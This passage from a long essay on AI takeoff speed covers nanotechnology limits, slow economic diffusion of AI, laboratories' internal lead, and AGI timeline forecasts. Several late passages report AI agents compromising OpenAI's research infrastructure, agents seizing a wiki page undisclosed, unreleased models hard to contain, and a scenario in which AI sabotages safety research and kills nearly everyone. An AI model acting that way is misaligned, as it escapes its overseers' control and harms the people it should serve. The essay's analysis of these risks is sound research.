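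This answer works only if somebody already has the molecular computers. It explains why a world with mature nanotechnology would be unstable, but it doesn't explain how one laboratory could reach that stage alone. Yudkowsky himself thought nanotechnology might develop gradually across many countries, and he did not really expect the emulated-minds scenario to happen.

In Yudkowsky's later scenarios, the superintelligence comes first and invents the nanotechnology. It starts with molecular machines like those in living cells and uses them to build a second generation from stronger materials. He has said the second generation would be to bacteria what aeroplanes are to birds. He presents the story as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so showing that this technology won't work would not fully answer him, because an AI much cleverer than people might find another route. But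 a lower bound should be something one can count on, and after 40 years of human work nobody knows whether the second generation is possible.

### Can better thinking replace experiments?

The main objection to a sudden leap in physical power is that experiments take time, however fast the experimenter thinks. An AI that can play 100,000 games of Go in a minute can't prepare diamond surfaces at that rate, and it may have to wait for people to deliver equipment, clean samples and find out why the last test failed.

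Suppose that human scientists would need 20 years to develop a nanofactory, with 12 years of thinking and eight years of experiments that have to be done in sequence. A superintelligence that thought a million times faster would finish the thinking in about six minutes, but the experiments would still take eight years.

It could save time in two ways. Good simulations would let it skip many experiments, and automated laboratories could do the remaining ones faster. In the same invented example, the whole project would then take about this long:

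| Experiments that simulation replaces | Laboratories at the usual speed | Laboratories four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 2 years |
| 90% | 10 months | 10 weeks |
| 99% | 4 weeks | 1 week |

A superintelligence could therefore cut the time from years to weeks, but only if it could predict the results of nearly every experiment. The table also leaves out the time it takes to build the faster laboratories, which may be a year or more.

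People who expect a fast transition think such predictions are possible. Human researchers do many experiments because they have limited time to think about each one. A million superintelligent researchers could learn much more from existing results, choose the most informative next test, and try several designs at once. They would also have far more computing power for simulations than the small teams that have worked on nanotechnology so far. If people cooperated, they could do physical work for the AI while robots took over the routine tasks.

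The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for anything but very small systems, so physicists simulate larger ones with approximations. For a common kind of approximation, the computing required grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so a structure ten times as large takes about a thousand times as much. That is another three years of growth in effective compute, if all of it carried over to simulation. Machine learning can greatly reduce the computing needed for some of these calculations, but it can't guarantee that an approximation remains accurate for a kind of machine that nobody has tested.

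The diamond tool shows the risk of relying on simulations, which disagreed sharply about whether it would work. A superintelligence would no doubt write better simulations, but it would still need measurements to know which ones to trust.

AlphaFold is the best evidence on both sides. It can predict in minutes a protein structure that might once have taken a laboratory months or years to determine, which is the kind of time saving a fast transition requires. But it learned from more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over about half a century, and no comparable dataset exists for stiff molecular machinery. An AI that started with proteins would have plenty of data for its first steps, but less and less as its designs moved away from biology.

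The first superintelligence therefore seems very unlikely to develop mature nanotechnology within hours of its creation. Months or a few years seem possible if the technology can work at all and the AI can use large laboratories. Working in secret would probably take longer, because the AI could not openly recruit thousands of people or order equipment on a large scale.

Snodin expected it to be obvious for many years that advanced nanotechnology was coming, with companies and universities competing openly as they do in AI. Even a secret government project would probably be noticed when well-known scientists stopped publishing. He acknowledged that powerful AI could shorten this period a great deal. But the AI would still have to acquire microscopes, robots and very pure materials before it had any nanofactories, and their suppliers would notice the orders.

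## How fast do AI capabilities spread through the economy?

AI capabilities reach people quickly but change the economy slowly. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of users in a day, while hospitals, factories and government offices may take decades to reorganise their work around it. The main exception is the AI laboratories, which can use a new model before releasing it. A sudden leap in capabilities might therefore affect AI research at once and most of the world only gradually.

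### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for gradual effects in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption grows, and it may require firms to reorganise and governments to change the law. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives programming as an example. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals who make simple apps with it are the early adopters.

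The stages run at different speeds. A laboratory may improve a model within months, but a product also has to be reliable, its users have to learn what to trust it with, and their employer may have to rewrite contracts and safety rules. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stress that they don't expect capabilities to stall. They expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so only evidence about how people use AI can really test their argument, and neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of it.

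Some researchers expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can kill people. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but it counted uses such as typing up dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from handing decisions to a machine, and a better model doesn't remove any of these barriers. But liability could eventually encourage adoption if courts came to regard doctors who ignored AI as negligent.

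Earlier technologies have often already sped up the easy parts of a job, so AI may speed up work that wasn't causing the delay. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the costs are well known. In law, competition can cancel out the gains, because if both sides in a lawsuit can produce ten times as many documents, neither is necessarily better off.

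*To What Extent Is Intelligence the Bottleneck?*, a popular essay, offers a gloomier thought experiment in which a large bureaucracy receives a brilliant planning system and uses it to make better slides defending what it already planned to do. The essay leaves open whether new organisations built around AI would outcompete the old ones. That may matter more than whether the old ones can reform, because much of the change in past technological revolutions came from new workplaces.

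### The electric factory

American factories took about 40 years to turn electricity into much higher productivity. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used their experience to explain why computers had not yet made workers visibly more productive. Pethokoukis (2023) quotes David's dates in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan had working light bulbs by 1879, and Edison's first central power stations followed in 1881. At the turn of the century, only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machines. Neither share reached half until about 1920.

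The main reason for the delay was that the old factories still worked. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how owners replaced their equipment in stages. Originally, one steam engine turned long steel shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to rows of machines. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. They could remove the shafts altogether only when every machine had its own motor. They could then build light single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order that materials moved through them. Most of the benefit came from that rearrangement, which usually required a new building.

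Adoption can be slow when owners modernise only when they rebuild. Suppose factories last 40 years and 2.5% of the original ones are replaced each year. After ten years, a quarter of the industry is modern. If the industry also doubles in size in that time and all the new factories are modern, the share is about 63%. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of David's article, the best electric factories did appear first in industries where demand was booming.

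David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that US manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to labour and capital for about three decades. In the 1920s the rate rose to more than 5%. Their figures and Devine's together show how long electrification went on before output per hour responded:

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
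|---|---|---|
| 1889 | About 0.3% | 27% |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 15% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 12% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 72% |

In 1919, productivity still gave little sign that electric motors had made much difference. It surged in the years that followed, but electricity wasn't the only cause. The end of mass immigration from Europe had made labour scarce, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. David and Wright think high wages, cheaper electricity and good conditions for investment all contributed.

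A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but leaves their jobs unchanged has done roughly what those early owners did when they replaced the engine and kept the belts. The firm can redesign those jobs without a new building, so AI could spread faster than electric motors did. But David noted that a firm's data and procedures, unlike a factory, never physically wear out, so the firm may never have to replace them.

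### What the surveys count

Adoption figures for 2026 range from a quarter of businesses to more than a billion people, mostly because they count different things.

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI in any business function, and *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of establishments do. That is 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier, so adoption is gradual but slightly faster than they expected. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. The Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025, so these figures can't be compared directly with those from earlier years.

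Gallup's employee survey, reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. This is compatible with the Census figure, which counts firms, so a corner shop has the same weight as a large office. Suppose 90 firms have five employees each and ten firms have 200 each. If all ten large firms and 15 of the small ones use AI, then only 25% of firms use it, but those firms employ 85% of the workers. The two figures can also differ because some employees use AI without telling anyone at work.

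In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, a share that had stopped growing. Even a tiny effect counted, so most companies had either gained nothing or couldn't detect a gain.

OpenAI reported by far the largest figure, 1.2 billion weekly users, in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Most of them presumably use ChatGPT. The figure doesn't distinguish people who ask for one recipe a week from programmers who run agents all day.

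Narayanan and Kapoor would call that last figure evidence of deployment, which they distinguish from diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI put reasoning models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day, even though hundreds of millions of people had access to these much more capable models.

The later release of GPT-5 complicates their argument. It chose automatically when to reason, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. A single change to the product removed most of a delay that had seemed to come from users' habits. Developers can probably repeat this wherever AI works inside software people already use, but they can't where a hospital has to retrain its nurses or a city has to approve a building.

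### Productivity and jobs

Official statistics don't yet show a clear productivity boom from AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that US output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

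Useful gains could still be too small to see in those statistics. If the 16% of employees who use AI daily each produced 10% more, and everyone else produced the same amount as before, total output would rise by 1.6%. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT appeared, that is 0.4 percentage points a year, which could easily go unnoticed amid the usual variation in productivity growth.

People also don't necessarily work less when they use AI. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an analysis in which ActivTrak, a workplace software company, found that AI users worked 90 minutes a day more than other employees. AI may have created extra work for them, or the people with the most work may have been the most eager to try it.

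The measured effect on jobs is modest too. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The count leaves out jobs that companies stopped filling, and it may include layoffs that employers would have made anyway and blamed on AI because it was convenient.

Even if AI spreads slowly on average, its effects may come in bursts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. Offices might therefore experiment with AI for years while employment hardly changes, then reorganise around it within a few months when a recession forces them to cut costs.

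### Driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is an example of AI embedded in a physical object. It grew out of a project Google started in 2009, and by November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is still very little driving on a national scale. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, or about 270 million every 45 minutes.

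The distance Waymo analysed is also too short to show reliably whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so average human drivers would cause roughly three deaths over that distance, and a few more or fewer could be luck. Injury crashes are common enough for a reliable comparison. A safety-critical product has to operate on a large scale before anyone can be confident about its worst failures, but regulators are reluctant to allow this until they have that confidence.

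On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

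Waymo's fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers do, but its cars share their software, which helps explain California's decision. When a person drives into a closed lane, the police can deal with that person. When a Waymo car does it, thousands of others might make the same mistake in the same situation. Once Waymo finds a solution, every car can have it almost immediately. Shared software therefore makes driverless cars spread less smoothly than human skills do, with sudden stops as well as sudden improvements. Waymo also has to buy and maintain the cars, build depots and win permission in each new place, and it can't do any of this by updating software.

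### Could one group run far ahead?

If AI spreads slowly, whoever develops it first might leave everyone else behind. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher on the future of technology, considered this danger in 1998, in the same exchange with Vinge that More and Chislenko joined. He began with the pessimistic case, in which each advance helps its owner make the next one and advances come faster than they spread. The gap between leaders and followers would then grow exponentially.

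He doubted that it would come to that, because trade, publication and imitation all help the followers advance. Information is especially easy to share, since the seller still has it after the sale. In the 1980s, when hardly anyone but the rich had a mobile phone, Swedes nicknamed it the "yuppie's teddy bear". A decade later it was no longer a status symbol.

Sandberg also thought that a small group would lack the necessary knowledge. As technology grows more complicated, a project needs specialists from more fields, and a group that hires them all is no longer small. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely would be between a small nation and the entire world economy in size. The history of nuclear weapons supports his view, since the United States built them first but couldn't stop other countries from following.

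AI weakens the argument about specialists, because one model can supply expert knowledge in hundreds of fields. It can't supply a chip factory in the same way, so Sandberg's minimum may have fallen a lot for knowledge but still be close to the whole world economy for equipment.

His equalising forces also depend on the leaders selling or publishing their work, as Google did when it published the transformer. If a laboratory keeps a new model to itself, rivals have to hire its staff, steal its secrets or make the same discovery themselves.

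When AI progress speeds up, the same delay leaves a rival further behind, so diffusion must also speed up to keep competitors as close as before. DeepMind estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a rival six months behind has about a third as much effective compute as the leader. If growth accelerated to a hundredfold a year, a six-month delay would leave the rival with a tenth, and it would have to cut the delay to three months to keep its one-third share.

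### Inside the laboratories

The main objection to the gradual view is that slow adoption elsewhere doesn't limit what an AI laboratory can do with its own models. The argument has four steps:

1. A laboratory can use a new model as soon as it works, without waiting to turn it into a product or persuade customers to buy it.
2. Much of its research consists of programming and computer experiments, which current models do well.
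3. The people who use the model work alongside the people who built it, so they can quickly change the model, their own jobs or both.
4. The resulting research leads to a better model, which the laboratory again adopts first.

When a hospital buys software, Narayanan and Kapoor's stages take place in different organisations, but in an AI laboratory they can all take place in one building within a week. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. At the time, three-quarters of US businesses did not use AI.

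AI labs also have better models than their customers do. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. The unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Some staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

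The size of the gap is hard to judge from employees' accounts, but some of the internal models' results, such as the 3SUM proof, are already public. If companies withhold their best systems for longer, the gap will widen, and surveys of ordinary businesses will become an even worse guide to AI's capabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence because external bottlenecks limit both how people build AI and how they deploy it, and a better technical design can't remove them. Scott Alexander disagrees, and regards recursive self-improvement as a central point of dispute. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence.

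On this point the evidence of 2026 favours Alexander. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. A year later METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement was achieved. But their account of hospitals and courts doesn't depend on what happens inside Anthropic. It could remain accurate for years after a laboratory built a superintelligence because, as More argued, the superintelligence would still need slower institutions to cooperate before it could change much outside the laboratory.

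### Money, chips and power

Laboratories still depend heavily on the wider economy for money. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and spent more than twice that, leaving an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

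Investors can cover such gaps for a while. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November raised about $81 billion, but that is only 9% of its commitments. Investors are paying now because they expect businesses to buy far more AI later. If businesses adopt it more slowly than expected, money for the next data centre could run short even while the models keep improving. Slow diffusion would then limit capability, perhaps a few years later. A laboratory that kept its best models internal would make the shortage worse, unless it could earn enough from weaker models or from the best models' discoveries.

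Chips are at least as hard to do without. According to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had only about 7% as much computing capacity as the world's largest AI data centre. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less efficient. If a company of Huawei's size, with strong government support, can't quickly make enough chips, an AI laboratory is unlikely to manage it alone.

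The buildings and electricity come from some of the slowest parts of the economy. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses as much power as roughly 800,000 American homes, and it may need a new power station and new power lines. Lichtenberg reports that companies' AI-related investment worldwide will exceed $1 trillion in 2026. Goldman Sachs estimates that US construction employment connected with data centres has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the broader trend since 2022. Even a superintelligence would have trouble making that many people work faster, at least until robots could do their work.

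All this restrains a laboratory much more over five years than over five months. Even if investors lose interest, its existing chips will keep running as long as it can pay for electricity and staff. If its spending stopped growing, DeepMind's growth factors imply that its effective compute would still rise 4.5-fold a year, instead of about elevenfold. If AI then doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, from threefold to ninefold a year, effective compute would rise 13.5-fold a year, faster than it would with growing spending alone. Whether the laboratory could sustain that rate would depend on how much its automated researchers could learn from experiments on its existing chips.

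## How do these views change forecasts of the pace?

Forecasters' beliefs about shortcuts affect whether they assume each advance will take more or less time than the one before. Those who expect AI to speed up its own development assume the later steps will be shorter, and some of them expect superintelligence within about a decade. Others expect bottlenecks to lengthen the later steps and predict dates decades away, sometimes from the same kind of data.

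### A ten-billion-fold increase

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade. A developer could then run ten billion copies of an AI system, more than the number of people on Earth, for every copy it can run today.

Small differences in the yearly rate compound into large ones over ten years. The three factors multiply to 11.25-fold growth a year before rounding down, or 32-billion-fold in a decade. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, as one estimate in the report suggests, growth over the decade is about 33-trillion-fold. If they improve threefold but spending stops growing today, it is 3.4-million-fold.

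How capability depends on effective compute is a separate assumption. Suppose a system now scores 10 on some scale. Each tenfold increase in effective compute might add one point if capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, or multiply the score by ten if capability rises in proportion. A feedback loop changes how fast effective compute grows. In the last column below, each tenfold increase makes growth 10% faster, so the first takes a year, the next 11 months and the one after that 10 months.

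| Years from now | Effective compute, steady growth | Score if logarithmic | Score if proportional | Effective compute with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | 11 | 100 | 10-fold |
| 3 | 1,000-fold | 13 | 10,000 | 2,200-fold |
| 5 | 100,000-fold | 15 | 1 million | 2.3-million-fold |
| 10 | 10-billion-fold | 20 | 100 billion | Over 10²⁵-fold |

The feedback formula reaches infinity after 11 years, so real growth would have to stop following it before then. After three years, though, the feedback makes a difference of little more than a factor of two. That is well within the uncertainty of today's estimates, so someone watching the data could easily miss it.

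Even in the logarithmic case, superintelligence could arrive soon if the required score is low enough. A required score of 15, for example, would be reached in five years. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its short timelines, uses a similar logarithmic rule. In its model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which is currently rising by about 15 points a year. The group also finds that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, so steady gains on the index have come with exponential growth in revenue.

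### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast built around a feedback loop. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, summarises it in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). In the scenario, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and has almost fully automated coding a year later. Automated research then leads to superintelligence in about a year, and robots start building more robots in 2028.

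The authors were never confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. That was close to their most likely year, but earlier than the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tracks those dates for Lifland and for Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author. Both define AGI strictly, as AI that matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every kind of intellectual work.

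| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Their disagreement has shrunk from 31 years to about four, mostly because Lifland changed his mind. A revision in mid-2026 brought the group's dates slightly closer again.

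AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the change in April. The group's main milestone is the "Automated Coder", AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo had thought this would require an 80% time horizon of three years. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered the requirement to one year, and he also cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

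A simple extrapolation shows how much those two judgements matter. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. If a year has 2,000 working hours, reaching a three-year horizon takes 12.3 doublings, or 5.7 years at 5.5 months each. Reaching a one-year horizon takes 10.7 doublings, or 3.6 years at four months each. The full model is more complicated, but Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder moved by a similar amount, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

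Because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers:

months left = doubling time × log₂((target speed-up − 1) ÷ (current speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over unaided speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. Those estimates put an Automated Coder about 21 months away. The wait would be 44 months if programmers are now only 1.04 times as fast, roughly the lowest figure he considers plausible, and 13 months if they are four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in April. The wait varies much less than the starting gain because the method assumes exponential growth. If the gain took ten months to double instead of five, the wait would be twice as long.

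A third method, based on revenue, gives a similar date. Kokotajlo finds the agreement somewhat reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The group has also slowed the takeoff in its forecast. In its model, automated researchers used to benefit from better algorithms immediately, but the model now includes the time needed to train a new system with them. This is the limit on generation time that Ord describes, and it makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. In the interview, Lifland gives a median of two years from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, with a one-in-five chance that it takes more than about ten. He thinks a fast explosion would depend most on how quickly AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. He also thinks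 hardly anyone has publicly studied this.

Long tails also explain why his dates seem not to add up. His medians for the Automated Coder and AGI were 2032 and 2035, three years apart, but his median for the step between them was only about 15 months. If two stages each take one, two or six years with equal odds, the median for each is two years, but the median for both together is seven, because one long delay is enough to make the total long.

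By the group's own scoring, the world has so far moved 70 to 90% as fast as the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group's forecasts now assume that development is as fast as technically feasible, so any deliberate slowdown would make the real dates later.

### Broad automation first

Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, also started from revenue but got a much later date. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years for AI to automate all remote work, and a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less. He valued the world's remote work at roughly $20 trillion a year in wages and estimated that Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially.

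He expected Nvidia's growth to slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after adjusting for inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. In his preferred forecast, Nvidia's growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling.

That assumption accounts for most of the delay. Seven doublings at one a year take seven years. If the growth rate falls by 30% after each doubling, they take 26 years. If a feedback loop instead makes each doubling 10% shorter than the last, they take just over five years.

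Erdil also disagrees with *AI 2027* about what AI will automate first. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will automate coding and AI research well before most other work. He thinks a researcher's job is as messy as other office jobs, so AI that could do it could do most of the others as well. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which he wrote with Matthew Barnett, lists 14 tasks that medical scientists do and says only six can be done with abstract reasoning alone. However, medical scientists are a poor guide to AI research because AI researchers can run their experiments on computers.

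The article's economic argument is stronger. Research and development account for only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, while extra equipment and buildings account for about half. A company with AI that could do any job would therefore probably earn more by selling it for ordinary work than by using it only for research. But an AI laboratory can put research first if it expects better models to earn more later.

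Erdil gave only about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times as fast for a few months without much more hardware. He admitted that his arguments against such a speedup were not very strong. Evidence from 2026 counts against part of his view, since AI has changed work inside the laboratories far more than in the wider economy. But METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, while computing power was still growing. That is far short of the speedup he doubted.

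### OpenAI's target for 2028

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system could set its own research questions.

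OpenAI's planned automated researcher is more ambitious than the Automated Coder, which only has to write software, yet OpenAI wants it slightly earlier than Kokotajlo's April median for the Automated Coder. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Most of what separates an automated intern from an automated researcher therefore seems to be research taste.

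OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target, and companies can set ambitious targets to motivate staff or attract investors. OpenAI met its previous target on time, though by its own measurement. It doesn't promise an intelligence explosion after March 2028. It expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its figures for agent use, and it admits that it doesn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

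### What the surveys asked

Larger panels forecast much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and members of the public, conducted from April 20 to May 11. Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 had also answered the first survey in the series nine months earlier.

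The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. To count as AGI, a system had to be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance at 80%. Assuming that it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

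The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, so someone with the median expert's views would reach even odds overall only around 2057. The wording also makes the dates later, because the system has to be on sale, affordable and convincing to most of the panel. Even so, the AI Futures Project expects AI to match the very best experts much sooner.

The same panel has already underestimated one short-term trend. It expected the longest 80% time horizon to be between three and four hours at the end of 2026, but METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, before the survey closed. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If 80% horizons doubled every 129 days, as METR's 50% horizons have done since 2023, they would reach eight hours about six months after Mythos Preview. The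 80% horizons may well be growing more slowly, but the experts' forecast of 2030 still looks late.

Experts also thought AI could change the world before it met the institute's definition of AGI. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would at least rival that of agriculture by 2040, while the median expert's dates imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

Unlike these questions, a pilot survey that METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute published in August 2025 tried to isolate the feedback loop. Respondents estimated how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if AI reached certain hypothetical levels of skill at AI research. This is a better way to ask about an intelligence explosion, because people who disagree about when AI will reach a level can still agree about what would follow. But only eight experts and ten superforecasters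 took part, so the survey can't show what AI researchers in general believe.

### Vinge's window

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept the same dates in 2010. It did not arrive before 2005, and four years remain before the end of 2030. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI falls within Vinge's window, Lifland's falls a few years after it, and the median expert's falls about two decades after it.

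With steady tenfold growth each year, effective compute would increase 10,000-fold in those four years. With the mild feedback loop in the table, it would increase about 56,000-fold, a gain equal to less than one extra year of steady growth. If a 10,000-fold increase isn't enough, superintelligence could arrive by Vinge's date only with a much stronger loop or some other leap.

Vinge thought one of the best reasons to expect a singularity was that many different projects might lead to it. If four routes, such as AI and Digital Gaia, each had an independent 20% chance of succeeding by some date, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 59%. But the routes depend on many of the same advances in computing, and nearly all the recent progress has come through AI, so this calculation exaggerates the odds.

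### Warning time

The speed of a takeoff matters because people need time to notice a failure, find its cause and change what they do. If that takes a year, a ten-year takeoff allows about ten rounds of learning, a two-year takeoff (Lifland's median) allows two, and a one-week takeoff allows none.

Gradualists expect people to get plenty of practice with advanced AI before it far surpasses them. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, predicts messy years or even decades in which AI is somewhat better than people but not utterly beyond them. Serious but recoverable failures would serve as "wake-up calls" that give people a reason to act.

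In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August, it restricted its Astra model further because of the model's possible hacking ability. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but most of that work moved to other models, whose use of computing power rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

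Other people can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. In September, Fortune reported evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that the company had not disclosed it.

Forecasters also disagree about where a warning would appear. Erdil and Barnett expect waves of job losses that nearly everyone notices, then a profound change in public opinion, before AI causes explosive growth. If *AI 2027* is right, the best warning is the speed of research inside a few companies, and employment statistics may look fairly normal until very late. In that case, a government that watched only the labour market would miss most of its warning time.

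Gradual progress can still be too fast for institutions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines a century of technological progress squeezed into a decade. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. It would be as if technology advanced at its usual speed but people were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. The paper also mentions a key US meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine, which took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because the regulator had to give 15 days' public notice. At ten times the pace, almost ten months' worth of normal progress would occur during the same delay.

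Gradual arrival also doesn't guarantee that people will act on a warning. *AI 2027* contains no single leap in capability. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, someone leaks them to the press, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down while China is only a few months behind. In one ending the committee votes to continue, and by 2030 the AI has killed nearly everyone. In the other they slow down briefly and are lucky. Lifland says the team tried to write a good ending with a much longer slowdown, but couldn't make the politics believable. The scenario shows how a series of small steps could end in disaster, though it isn't evidence that this will happen.

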